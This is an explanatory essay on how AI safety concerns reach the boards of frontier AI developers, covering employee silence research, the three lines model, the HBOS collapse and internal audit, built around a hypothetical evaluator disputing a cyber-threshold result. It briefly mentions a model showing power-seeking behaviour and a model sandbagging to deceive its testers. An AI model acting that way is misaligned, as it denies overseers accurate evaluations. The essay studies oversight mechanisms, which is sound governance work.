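# Corporate Governance Proposals for Bringing AI Safety Concerns to the Board

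## How safety concerns reach, or fail to reach, a company's directors

Corporate governance is the set of rules, roles and reporting lines through which a company's directors direct and oversee the people who run it. It matters for public safety at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they largely set their own rules for deciding when a new model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published such rules in a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards each one requires.

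Employees must apply the framework to each model, and they can disagree about the result. Researchers have proposed that frontier developers borrow structures from banking, accounting and other industries, such as internal auditors and risk committees, so that warnings about AI risk reach the directors. Whether one employee's warning would reach them depends on what directors do and how they get information.

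### What a board does and what it knows

The board of directors is the highest authority inside a company. The G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, issued in 2023, describe its job as guiding strategy, choosing and if necessary replacing the chief executive, and specifying what kinds of risk the company will accept, and how much. Directors also owe a duty of care, which requires them to act on a fully informed basis. According to the principles, good practice takes this to mean that directors have satisfied themselves that the company's main information and compliance systems are sound. A director who never hears of a problem may therefore still have failed in her duty if she never asked how such problems would be reported to her.

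Some directors are executives who run the company day to day, and the rest are non-executives. In some countries the non-executives form a separate supervisory board, often with employee representatives on it, while in others both groups sit on a single board. The OECD wants enough directors to be independent of management for the board to judge management objectively, and it considers it good practice for the chair and chief executive to be different people.

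Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describes the problem in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Non-executive directors work part-time, so they rely on what executives tell them, and executives may tell them what they think the board wants to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who knows more and may want something different. Here the principal is the board, which is legally responsible for overseeing risk, and the agents are the executives. When OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023, some members reportedly believed he had been withholding information from them.

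Schuett's account covers reporting between executives and directors, but information also gets lost lower down. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews research going back to the 1960s and cites several studies in which subordinates played down the negative parts of what they told their superiors. At a frontier developer, a test result might pass through a team lead, a head of research and the chief executive, each of whom could soften it a little in good faith, before a director sees one line about it on a slide.

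### An evaluator, her research lead and ten days

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a frontier developer tests new models for dangerous capabilities. She concludes that the next model, due for release in ten days, has crossed the threshold for assisting cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. Crossing it triggers safeguards that the company has not finished building. Her research lead has read the same results but thinks that the test was easier than a real attack and that the model is still below the threshold.

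Schuett has a harsher example, in which an engineer sees early signs of power-seeking behaviour in a model and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The evaluator's case is milder, but in one respect harder to handle, because she has no misconduct to report, only a judgement that a competent colleague rejects. He may be right, since, as Schuett points out, it is often unclear how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behaviour in the world. But Schuett gives reasons not to leave the matter with the lead. The people who build a model often run its evaluations too, and may downplay worrying results without noticing. A pause is also extremely costly, which gives everyone involved a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

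Directors could learn about this model in different ways. The chief risk officer, the senior executive responsible for a company's risk management, sends the board routine reports on the current level of risk and what the company is doing about it. Such a report would list the model as below the threshold, because that is what the company concluded. It would record the decision accurately, but directors who read it would not know that anyone had argued about it.

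The chief audit executive heads internal audit, a department independent of senior management that evaluates risk management and reports to the board. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that account, for example by warning that the company's method for evaluating risks is flawed. Specialists call this evidence-based judgement "assurance". Auditors might well discover that the developer's cyber tests are unreliable, but this would take time, and the finding could easily arrive months after the release.

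The evaluator's dissent is one person's claim that the company has got a particular decision wrong, and it comes while the company can still change that decision. It is more specific than an audit finding and arrives sooner, but nobody has checked it, and in an ordinary reporting structure no executive is responsible for passing it on.

Directors cannot and should not hear every disagreement in a research department. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", which sets in when a board receives many uncoordinated reports, and a research lead who settles most technical disputes himself is doing his job. The problem arises when an evaluator disputes a lead's decision and the same lead decides whether the dispute goes any further. Escalation means passing an unresolved concern to someone with more authority. The evaluator needs something stronger, a protected route that lets her take her concern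 to directors without the managers involved being able to block it and without losing her job.

### Why insiders stay silent

She may never try to use one. Milliken and her colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other fields, recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large American university. Of the 40, 34 recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a superior. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up at work. The subjects they avoided included two that the evaluator's concern touches on, a colleague's or boss's competence (37.5% of respondents) and disagreement with company policies or decisions (22.5%).

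Respondents could give several reasons for their silence, and punishment was not at the top of the list:

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing the job or a promotion | 22.5% |
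| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |

Much of the reluctance to raise concerns comes from loyalty, or something close to it. One woman in financial services liked her boss and did not want him to feel that she was snitching. Schuett describes insiders caught between their values and their loyalty to the organisation. An evaluator who raises a concern about one model will still need her research lead's goodwill on the next. A rule against dismissal does little for someone who mainly fears that colleagues will stop inviting her to meetings.

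The percentages are rough because the sample is small and the respondents were fairly young and describing their own past. The researchers think that any wish to look good would have led people to under-report silence, since MBA students like to see themselves as people who speak up. The finding that seems most relevant to a safety team is that 26 of the 34 believed colleagues knew of the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. A research lead could therefore mistake a lack of objections for agreement.

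Doubt that anyone will act also appears in later work by one of the same researchers. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees across many industries. They found that employees' sense of powerlessness plays a key role in their silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*.

People who do speak up have good reason to fear retaliation. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 cases from public lists of well-known whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of these people suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the career prospects of 43% to 57%. The figures are ranges because some case records are incomplete. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains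 only famous cases in which the report had some effect, so the rates may not hold for ordinary complaints that never made the news. Half of the whistleblowers first reported internally, but more than 80% made their last report to someone outside. If the same pattern holds at AI companies, a developer that mishandles the first report should expect later ones to go outside the company.

Evidence from AI companies is thinner and comes mostly from campaigners. For *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) interviewed an unstated number of current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, which is close to what the MBA students feared. The group separately reviewed six publicly named AI whistleblowers and found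 that they had raised concerns internally before disclosing them outside, but these six cannot represent people who gave up after the first refusal.

Confidentiality is another reason employees stay silent. The Information reports that until 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, and that the company has since removed this policy. Some secrecy is legitimate, because the details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. This is one of the better arguments for a route to directors, because the evaluator could not safely tell a journalist what the model did but can tell her own board without making those details public.

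### Five questions for any proposal

A company can have a hotline, a risk committee and a values statement about openness and still give the evaluator no effective way to raise her concern. The answers to five questions about her case show whether a given structure would help her.

1. Who receives her concern? The OECD recommends that the audit committee or an ethics committee offer employees a confidential contact point, but for unethical or illegal behaviour that might also compromise the financial statements, which hardly describes a disputed cyber test. The recipient also needs to be free of conflicts. OpenAI's whistleblower channels ran through its legal team, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and the same team would have to respond on the company's behalf. For outside evaluators working inside a developer, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes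 a senior safety employee as the first recipient and an independent oversight body for serious or unresolved findings.

2. Can the managers involved stop it or edit it? Editing may do as much damage as blocking. "One evaluator believes that the model has crossed the threshold" can become "the team discussed the margin of error", and a director who reads the second sentence has no reason to ask anything.

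3. Is her identity protected? A confidential channel hides her name from everyone except the recipient, and an anonymous one hides it from the recipient too, which is what current and former AI employees asked for in the Right to Warn letter. Either may fail if only four people ran the test. OpenAI's safety framework lets any employee raise a possible violation under a "Raising Concerns Policy", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores it at 25% for speak-up culture because it guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

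4. What protects her job? No federal statute in the United States protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. They depend on a patchwork of state laws, court doctrines and statutes for particular industries. A breach of a safety framework may also break no law, so the AI Whistleblower Initiative argues that an employee who reports one has protection only if the company has written it into a policy that she can enforce in court. The wording matters too. She has a reasonable belief and cannot be certain, and a policy that protects only people who turn out to be right would be of little use to her.

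5. Must directors see it and answer, and by when? A duty to reply would speak to the quarter of Milliken's respondents who thought that raising an issue was pointless. The deadline matters just as much in her case. If a board meets once a quarter, a ten-day window picked at random contains a meeting about one time in nine. Unless someone has the power to call the directors together sooner, or to hold the release until they have answered, they will probably read her concern after the model is out.

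## The three lines model for AI companies

The three lines model is the broadest of the structures that researchers have proposed for AI companies, because it includes internal audit, the chief risk officer and the board's risk committee. It divides risk work among the people who take risks, the people who support and challenge them, and independent internal auditors. An evaluator who disputes her research lead's decision would want to know which of these people must listen to her and which can reach a board director.

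### A template from banking

Nobody is sure who invented the model. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, suggested a similar approach in 1999. The first explicit mention probably came in 2003, either in a report by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, or in a paper by Roman Kräussl. Consulting firms promoted the idea, according to the Actuaries Institute's *The Three Lines of Defence*, and the FSA used it as a model for managing risk in banks.

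The model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08, which widespread failures of risk management helped cause. Regulators began to recommend it and paid more attention to chief risk officers and board risk committees. In 2013 the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, published the version that most practitioners know.

*The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) describes how the three lines model works in a bank. The first line consists of the business units that earn revenue, such as trading desks. Their staff know the workflow, so they continuously run the detailed checks on each transaction. The second line includes risk management and compliance, which set control requirements for the business units and monitor whether the units meet them. Internal audit, the third line, assesses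 the organisation's risks at least once a year and periodically audits the units that look most exposed to risk.

The IIA revised the model in 2020 and dropped "defence" from its name, explaining that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defence (IIA, 2020). The revised version places the first two lines inside management and keeps internal audit independent of it. Management and internal audit each report to the governing body, normally the board of directors. The revision also answered a complaint from compliance officers that the 2013 version had put all of compliance in the second line and overlooked the compliance officer's role as a senior manager (Compliance and Ethics, *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*).

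### Schuett's version for an AI company

In 2022, a year before he made his case for internal audit, Schuett described how the full three lines model would work at research labs such as DeepMind and OpenAI and at technology companies such as Google and Microsoft. He found no sign that any of them had adopted it. The technology companies had risk management teams and internal auditors, but these mostly neglected the risks that AI poses to society. The research labs usually had neither. He assigns the work as follows.

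| Line | Who at an AI company | What they do about risk | Path to the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Research leads or product managers, then mid-level managers, up to the chief technology or chief scientific officer | Identify, estimate and reduce the risks of their own work, and comply with the law | Management reports continuously on its measures and on the overall level of risk |
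| Second | A risk management team under the chief risk officer, and a legal and compliance team | Supply expertise, and monitor and challenge the first line | The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee |
| Third | Internal audit, under the chief audit executive | Check the work of the first two lines independently | Internal audit reports directly to the board, mainly to its audit committee |

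The first line has several levels of responsibility. At a research lab, the lowest level is the research lead, who might use databases of past incidents to find risks, estimate their size with statistical simulations, and reduce them by fine-tuning a model or restricting access to it. Managers of whole research areas are above the leads, and one executive is at the top. Schuett advises against splitting the executive's role between two people, because each may then feel less responsible. The first line reports its work to the board in documents such as risk registers and model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model and its limits.

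The second line helps with whatever the researchers cannot do themselves, which might include interpreting a new regulation, drafting policies or running training. It also has to judge whether the first line's risk management works. Schuett expects it to use indicators such as the number of risks identified, the number of incidents and the share of staff trained, none of which would reflect a dispute about one model. Lawyers belong to the second line if they only advise, and to the first if they are responsible for the company's compliance.

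Schuett writes that technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams could also do second-line work, but that companies should "arguably" not give it to them. He reasons that these teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management, so a company would first have to prepare them, perhaps through workshops. This reason is rather weak by itself, because a clear mandate can change how a team sees its job. A stronger one might be that safety researchers often work closely with the people who train the models, and a second line needs some distance from the first. But following his advice would leave the people who know most about dangerous-capability tests outside the department responsible for challenging the results.

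Schuett argues that the model might catch mistakes. Two teams can each assume that the other is handling a risk, and a clear allocation of duties would expose the gap. Auditors could find practices that look good on paper but fail in use, which he considers one of the best arguments for the model. The board would also gain an ally inside the company who does not answer to the executives. He answers the objection that serious gaps are rare by citing the "moderate" and "severe" cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, but admits that no public data link those cases to gaps in responsibility. He describes the whole argument as theoretical.

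### The evaluator's concern, line by line

The evaluator and the research lead she works for, who is her opponent in the dispute, are both in the first line. On Schuett's chart, he is responsible for managing the project's risks, and he has done that by deciding that the model is below the cyber threshold. He has to report upwards the outcome of the evaluation and the level of risk as he understands it, but he does not have to mention that one of his staff disagrees.

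She could appeal to the chief scientific officer, who can overrule the lead. But that executive is responsible for the research programme as well as its risks, and the appeal would probably go through managers who have already planned for the release.

She would have to persuade people in the second line, starting with someone on the risk management team and ending with the chief risk officer. The second line has a duty to challenge the first and follows its work continuously, and the chief risk officer can speak to the board's risk committee without going through the research executives. For her concern to reach the board within ten days, a risk manager has to understand the cyber test well enough to see that her reading is plausible, and then decide that it justifies challenging a research lead who knows far more about the subject. The chief risk officer then has to judge the concern important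 enough for the committee, and be willing to raise it despite also reporting to the chief executive, who wants the AI model released. Any of them could decline in good faith, and the three lines model would not require them to tell a director that they had.

Internal audit has a more independent path to the board, but its periodic reviews would come too late for her, and an auditor might treat her complaint as input for next year's audit plan.

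The three lines model therefore gives reporting duties to managers, risk officers and auditors, but gives the evaluator no route of her own. Schuett's paper is about how departments divide their work, so it includes no procedure for an individual dissenter, no deadline for an answer and no protection against retaliation. The model would still help her a little, because at a lab without a second line there might be nobody outside her own management whose job includes questioning her research lead.

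### Wide adoption, little evidence

Outside AI, most large organisations seem to use the three lines model. Schuett cites a 2015 survey by Huibers of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% reported that their organisation followed the IIA's version. That figure leaves out respondents who did not know the model, so the share among all organisations is probably lower. In a 2021 survey by Bantleon and colleagues of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% reported that their organisation had implemented the model, as did 96% of those at financial institutions. The respondents in both surveys were internal auditors, whose own professional institute wrote the model, and they may report it as implemented when other staff have never heard of it.

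In 2022, Schuett found no high-quality study showing whether the three lines model reduces risk. There was some evidence that internal audit on its own helps. For the first and second lines, he found one study, by Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi, of the 500 largest companies in Denmark. Companies that followed the practices of these two lines more closely had better financial results, but profit is a poor measure of whether a company has protected other people from harm.

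Schuett tentatively suggests three reasons why there is so little evidence on the three lines model. Researchers cannot randomly assign management structures to companies. Scholars may prefer to study profits because practitioners care about them. Companies also implement the model in such different ways that they are hard to compare, a point Schuett credits to OpenAI's GPT-3. He treats past scandals at companies with three lines as weak evidence against the model, since those companies may have implemented it badly, and the model's popularity as weak evidence in its favour. Its popularity deserves even less weight than he gives it, because regulators recommended the model to banks after 2008, and its near-universal adoption in finance may mainly reflect banks following their supervisors' recommendations.

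Better evidence from banks would not settle whether the three lines model works for AI companies, because AI companies concentrate on research and the risks of a general-purpose technology are broader than those of a loan. Schuett concludes that a company should ask how to implement the model well. That advice is of limited help to someone deciding whether to rely on the model, because it assumes that a good implementation exists and that the company would recognise one.

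### How the lines fail

The best-known criticisms come from Arndorfer and Minto, who looked at what had gone wrong in banks that had embraced the model.

- Risk-takers in the first line have the wrong incentives. Their managers paid them for revenue and profit, and gave less weight to control. At UBS, a Swiss bank, traders built up large positions in American mortgage securities before 2007, while the general reports that reached top management had watered down the size of the exposure.

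- The second line lacks independence. Risk managers may formally report to the board, but day to day they talk to senior executives and to the business units, and over time they can come to share the views of the people they are supervising.

- The second line also lacks expertise. At the French bank Société Générale, a trader named Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised positions for more than a year. Back-office and risk staff noticed irregularities and questioned him several times, but he lied and nobody pressed him hard enough. Pay makes this worse, since banks reward people better for taking risks than for checking them.

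- Internal audit depends on the auditors' own judgement about where to look and how fast to work. UBS's auditors did review the critical mortgage desk and found weaknesses in its controls, then took months to finish the report.

Any of these could happen to the evaluator's concern. Kerviel's case is the least like hers, because he was deceiving his colleagues and her research lead is sincere. But a risk manager may find an honest expert harder to challenge than a liar, because the expert has no false documents to uncover and is better informed than the risk manager.

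Other critics think the model can make a company less careful. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya's worry that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Zhivitskaya adds that the extra layers are costly, and that the second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show. This last objection matters most for dissent, because a risk manager who receives a clean evaluation result has no way of knowing that someone on the team would have written it up differently.

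Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but denies that they discredit the model as a whole. He argues that practitioners have improved it over the years and now focus on making it more effective. He accepts that a company needs able and willing people, but thinks it needs a good structure too. He says that whether internal auditors intervene too late or side with management, as critics claim, depends on how a company sets up the internal audit function and whom it hires.

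Some critics have proposed adding lines. Arndorfer and Minto would make external auditors and bank supervisors a fourth line, sharing information with internal audit, though they warn that poor communication among the three could create new problems. *Beyond the three lines of defense* (Vousinas, 2021) proposes five lines for financial institutions, with external audit among the additions. Leech and Hanlon propose a different set, the "five lines of assurance", which gives the board and the chief executive a larger role. Schuett is sceptical, citing Davies and Zhivitskaya's view that more lines would over-complicate the model and that neither firms nor regulators want to change the structure. Banks have nevertheless been changing it on their own. *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander are among many that have added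 intermediate lines or assigned staff by what they do rather than by department.

Schuett's main defence is that failures come from poor implementation. This is hard to test because anyone can say it about any failure afterwards. A fairer test would look at a company whose structure outside experts had examined and approved before things went wrong.

### HBOS before the crisis

HBOS, formed by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland in 2001, failed in October 2008 and needed rescuing by Lloyds and the British taxpayer. In 2004 the accountancy firm PwC had reviewed its three lines and endorsed them, on condition that the central risk functions had "teeth" and challenged the bank's divisions rigorously. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that replaced the FSA, is the fullest account of what happened next. It concluded that the model looked appropriate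 in design but broke down in operation.

HBOS gave its divisions considerable independence. Each had its own risk staff, whom the bank counted as part of the first line and whose pay depended on the division's performance. The second line included Group Risk, a central department that could advise but not veto. Its first director, who took over in January 2005, had a background in sales. By mid-2007 the bank was appointing a third, who also had no background in risk.

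The worst gap at HBOS was in lending, the bank's main business. Internal audit did not assess the quality of credit decisions because it believed the expertise lay with Group Risk or with the business. Group Risk checked a sample of loans after approval, but only for whether the business had followed the approval process. Each line left the question to another, so effectively no independent department was judging whether the loans were any good. A parliamentary inquiry estimated that the corporate division alone lost about £25 billion on its loans between 2008 and 2011, a fifth of its loan book. Closing gaps like this is the first benefit Schuett expects from the three lines model.

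A frontier developer could easily repeat this mistake. Its auditors could confirm that a team had run the cyber evaluation on time and recorded the result correctly, but leave the specialists to decide whether the test resembled a real attack, which is what the evaluator and her lead disagree about.

Disagreements also tended to be settled before directors heard about them. Angela Smith, the bank's head of financial and operational risk, told the regulators that the second line was under pressure to agree with the divisions on a position the non-executive directors would accept. She said the committees where those directors reviewed risk were very consensual because people had tried to sort out the issues beforehand. The first Group Risk director recalled that, until about early 2008, reports to the board from both Group Risk and internal audit described the corporate business as steadily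 improving.

The parliamentary inquiry blamed the structure more than the regulators later did. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, whose findings appear in UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management and the Board”* (2013), called the weaknesses of group risk "a matter of design, not accident". It blamed Sir James Crosby, chief executive until 2005, his successor Andy Hornby, who failed to address the problem, and particularly the chairman, Lord Stevenson. The two verdicts are compatible because the regulators assessed the organization chart, which had three lines in the right order, while the Commission assessed how much power the second line had. An AI company could likewise appoint a chief risk officer and draw the reporting lines as Schuett recommends, but never give the officer authority to delay a release.

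HBOS also had most of what a fourth line would add. The FSA supervised the bank closely enough to commission PwC's review. KPMG, the external auditor, told the FSA that governance was good and that non-executive directors challenged management well, although it had concerns about the corporate division. In December 2004 the FSA found that group risk still lacked enough influence over the business, according to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*, and the bank's lending continued to grow. The Commission thought the FSA had taken too much comfort from reports by third parties whose interests differed from its own. The FSA already had information about problems at the bank, although Arndorfer and Minto could answer that supervisors, external auditors and internal auditors were not yet working together as they propose.

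### Paul Moore's warning and the bank's reply

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a second-line job. In a 2009 memorandum to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which Kamakura's *A case study in risk management failure* reproduces, he says that he reported to the finance director and oversaw whether executives were complying with FSA rules. The evaluator would have to persuade someone in a job like his, and she would want that person to warn the board, as Moore did. According to passages that The Independent quotes, he told the board that it ought to slow down and that the bank's sales culture was badly out of balance. He said that Crosby then dismissed him, telling him that he had lost the confidence of key executives and non-executives but refusing to explain why.

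The bank, however, said it had made Moore redundant in a restructuring and that his replacement was a banker with 20 years' experience who reported directly to the chief executive, the BBC reported. Hornby and Stevenson denied before the Treasury Committee that they had ignored warnings. An inquiry the bank had commissioned from KPMG attributed Moore's exit to personality clashes, not his warnings. According to MercoPress' *HBOS “too-rapid growth” investigation in the limelight* (2009), Crosby pointed out that Moore's claims had been investigated, but he still resigned as deputy chairman of the FSA, whose board he had joined while running HBOS.

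The bank's explanation has some merit. A risk chief who reports to the chief executive looks stronger than one who reports to the finance director, and the FCA and PRA accepted that a risk director does not need deep technical knowledge if her staff have it. But the new arrangement gave directors less contact with the person responsible for risk. The chairman of the audit committee told the regulators that the finance director had come to every meeting when he was in charge of risk, and that Crosby, who took over from him, came to perhaps one or two. Moore and Smith had both challenged the choice of the new Group Risk director, and by the end of 2005 they and the former finance director had all left.

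The KPMG inquiry was also less independent than Moore's case required. KPMG was the bank's auditor, and Moore, speaking to the Sunday Herald, questioned why it was investigating his allegations. This conflict of interest does not prove that KPMG's finding was wrong, but it means that the public record contains no investigation of his dismissal by anyone the bank was not paying. It is no longer possible to say with confidence whether Moore lost his job because of his warnings.

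He was right that the bank was growing too fast, as both official inquiries later agreed. But HBOS might still have failed if it had listened to him. His job concerned compliance with the regulator's rules, and his complaint about sales culture had little to do with the corporate loans that caused most of the damage.

Moore told the Banking Standards Commission that people in risk roles should not have to take their concerns to executives responsible for growth, according to City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*. Schuett's chief risk officer is in a better position than Moore was because she reports to a committee of directors as well as to the chief executive. But if the chief executive can dismiss her without the directors' consent, she has to consider the risk to her job before taking the evaluator's concern to them, and the evaluator is no better protected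 than she is.

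## Internal audit that reports to the board

An HBOS executive had the power to remove Paul Moore, whether or not his warnings were the reason. Internal auditors run the same risk because much of their work is finding fault with what senior colleagues do, so their professional body has written rules on who may hire and dismiss the head of internal audit. Those rules are the main reason to think that an audit chief could take the evaluator's concern to directors more safely than a risk officer could.

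### A department with its own line to directors

People often use "internal audit" for any audit that a company carries out on itself, such as a developer's staff checking their own model against a list of requirements. In corporate governance, the term means the separate department that makes up the third line, which is what Schuett proposes. A developer could therefore truthfully claim to audit every model internally without employing anyone whose job is to tell directors when the tests are poor.

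At the evaluator's company, the chief audit executive would report on how the company arrives at its risk ratings. The executive might tell the board that the research lead in charge of a project also settles disputes about its test results, and could do so without having an opinion about cyberattacks. Directors who read this alongside the chief risk officer's report would know that the model's rating was less certain than it looked.

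The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) make the board responsible for the internal audit department's independence. The board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, and management may only offer its opinion. The board also approves the department's budget, its work plan and the charter that defines its powers. It works with management to give auditors unrestricted access to the records and people they need. Directors should meet the chief audit executive without management present at least once a year, and the institute regards quarterly meetings as leading practice.

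Management, however, evaluates the chief audit executive's performance and sets the pay, while the board only offers input. An executive who cannot dismiss an auditor can still write a poor review and recommend a small bonus. The chief audit executive also reports to a manager on administrative matters. The institute prefers that this manager be the chief executive, because it thinks this gives auditors enough standing to challenge everyone else. At a frontier developer, that manager may be the person who most wants the model released.

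According to the institute, the chief audit executive should normally tell senior management about private discussions with the board, unless this would be inappropriate, for example because the discussion concerns a senior manager's impropriety. The evaluator is not accusing anyone of impropriety, so an auditor who followed this guidance would probably tell executives that the board had heard about a dispute over the cyber test. The executives could then quickly work out who had raised it.

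A company can also depart from these safeguards, which the institute calls "essential conditions". The chief audit executive may agree with the board and management that one of them is unnecessary, provided the executive records the reasons and the alternative arrangements. If the executive disagrees, the institute recommends documenting the reasons and making them available to whoever carries out the department's external quality assessment. This is a professional standard, so a developer would not break the law simply by ignoring it.

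Under the rule most useful to the evaluator, a chief audit executive who concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation's limits allow must discuss it with senior management and, if they do not resolve it, take it to the board. A developer's safety framework is arguably a written statement of such limits, so releasing a model above the threshold without the required safeguards would fit the rule well. But the duty begins only when the chief audit executive reaches that conclusion. An executive who listens to the evaluator and her research lead and cannot tell which of them is right has no duty under this rule to tell the board.

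### Schuett's case for audit at AI developers

Schuett first made his argument in 2023 and revised it in 2024. He expects some of developers' risk assessment methods to be flawed, because the field is young and many of the risks have no precedent. As far as he could tell, no department at these companies was responsible for identifying the flawed methods.

Auditors could look for several weaknesses in a developer's model evaluations. The company may never have tested for a particular capability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and ask industry bodies what other developers run. Laboratory results may not reflect how a model behaves in the world, so auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would help decision-makers judge how much weight to give a test. A model might one day be able to deceive its testers by deliberately performing badly (sandbagging),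 and auditors with enough technical skill could check for that themselves.

Internal auditors could also sit in on discussions of evaluation results and challenge interpretations that seem biased. This would help the evaluator more than any complaints procedure, because it would happen before she had a complaint to make. When her research lead said the test was easier than a real attack, an auditor could have asked what evidence he had and whether anyone had thought so before the score came in.

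Schuett would also have the department check the safety framework. He worries that staff under commercial pressure may comply with it only on paper, and suggests that auditors attend meetings, conduct interviews and read documents to see whether staff follow it in practice. The auditors could also commission outsiders to try to breach the company's security and report the weaknesses they find.

All of this is meant to give directors more accurate information, which they increasingly need. OpenAI's framework allowed its board to overrule management, and Anthropic's required the board to approve changes to the policy. Schuett writes that it is difficult to tell what an audit department would have changed in the 2023 dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive. He takes the episode only as evidence that gaps between what executives and directors know can have very large consequences.

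The last benefit he lists, and the closest to the evaluator's problem, is that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, a research lead "threatens to fire the engineer if they speak up". The engineer could go to the auditors, who would take the case to the board, and the directors could then raise it with management. Auditors would be easier to trust than other departments because they do not answer to management. Since they work for the company, the engineer could tell them dangerous technical details without leaking anything. They could also advise the engineer on other ways to protect themselves.

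Schuett concedes that this "is not a typical role of internal audit", although scholars have discussed it. This matters because the institute's safeguards protect the chief audit executive's job but not the engineer's, and Schuett names no rule that would stop the research lead from carrying out his threat. The role might also conflict with the department's other work. An auditor who has advised the engineer on how to protect themselves will struggle to persuade the research lead that the same department will judge the model's test results impartially. A company could reduce the problem by giving the two tasks to different auditors, though a new department may be too small for that.

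### What auditors could do in ten days

Schuett leaves open how a developer should set up the department. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines four choices: what to audit, who does the auditing, how often, and what information the auditors may see. Gomez, Buick and colleagues wrote the paper in an AI governance programme run by Arcadia Impact, a London organisation. It draws on practice elsewhere but does not test any of the options at a developer.

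Audits can look at the model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. A model audit checks whether the dangerous-capability tests measure what they should. It gives the most direct evidence about the danger, but it needs scarce specialists, slows down releases and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways to get round the model's safeguards. A system audit covers access controls, monitoring and incident response, among other things. A governance audit checks who decides on a release, what they know when they decide, and whether concerns reach them. It relies on interviews and documents, so it is the cheapest, and its findings last longest. But on its own it can approve a well-designed process that is failing in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the American credit bureau, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies in 2017 but failed to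 patch a known vulnerability, which attackers exploited.

The evaluator's dispute falls under both model and governance auditing. An auditor could decide whether her research lead had the proper authority to settle the dispute, a governance question, much faster than whether the test was easier than a real attack, which is a question about the model evaluation.

A developer could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do everything, or keep a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. Gomez and colleagues favour the third option. The company's own auditors know its systems and can read sensitive material without sending it outside, but outsiders may suspect them of "marking one's own homework". Auditors who come from the safety teams need a cooling-off period before they review controls they helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent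 and can start sooner, but it knows less about how the company works, may also be selling it consultancy, and would need access to some of the company's most dangerous information. A company can change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it outsourced its whole audit department in 2018 and then brought most of the work back in-house by 2024.

Information falls into four kinds of increasing sensitivity:

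- organisation charts and policies;
- descriptions of procedures;
- operational evidence such as interviews and incident records;
- technical material such as test logs and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge whether a control looks sensible on paper. They need interviews and incident records to find out whether people follow it, and technical material to check a model evaluation. The paper suggests ways to limit the security risk of this access, including secure rooms from which nobody can copy data and permissions that expire after a set period. A developer would have to set these up before the dispute began, since arranging them could easily take longer than ten days.

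The problem with internal audit in the evaluator's case is its frequency. Companies across industries usually audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release three between audits. Their alternatives are faster, but only one comes close to what she needs.

| Type of review | Speed | What it could do for the evaluator |
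| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual audit | The paper's sample plan allows 100 days for an audit of cyber-capability tests | Help only if auditors had reviewed the cyber tests before the dispute |
| Half-yearly or quarterly audit | Each one often takes several weeks | Help only if a recent review had covered the cyber tests |
| Ad hoc review | Six to eight weeks, with a weaker conclusion than a full audit | Begin before the release but finish after it |
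| Continuous auditing | Automated checks in real time or close to it | Show quickly that a test score and the company's rating disagree |

The 100 days are presumably staff time, which several auditors could share. But ten auditors would still need ten days each, and a research team would probably struggle to answer all their questions in the two weeks before a release.

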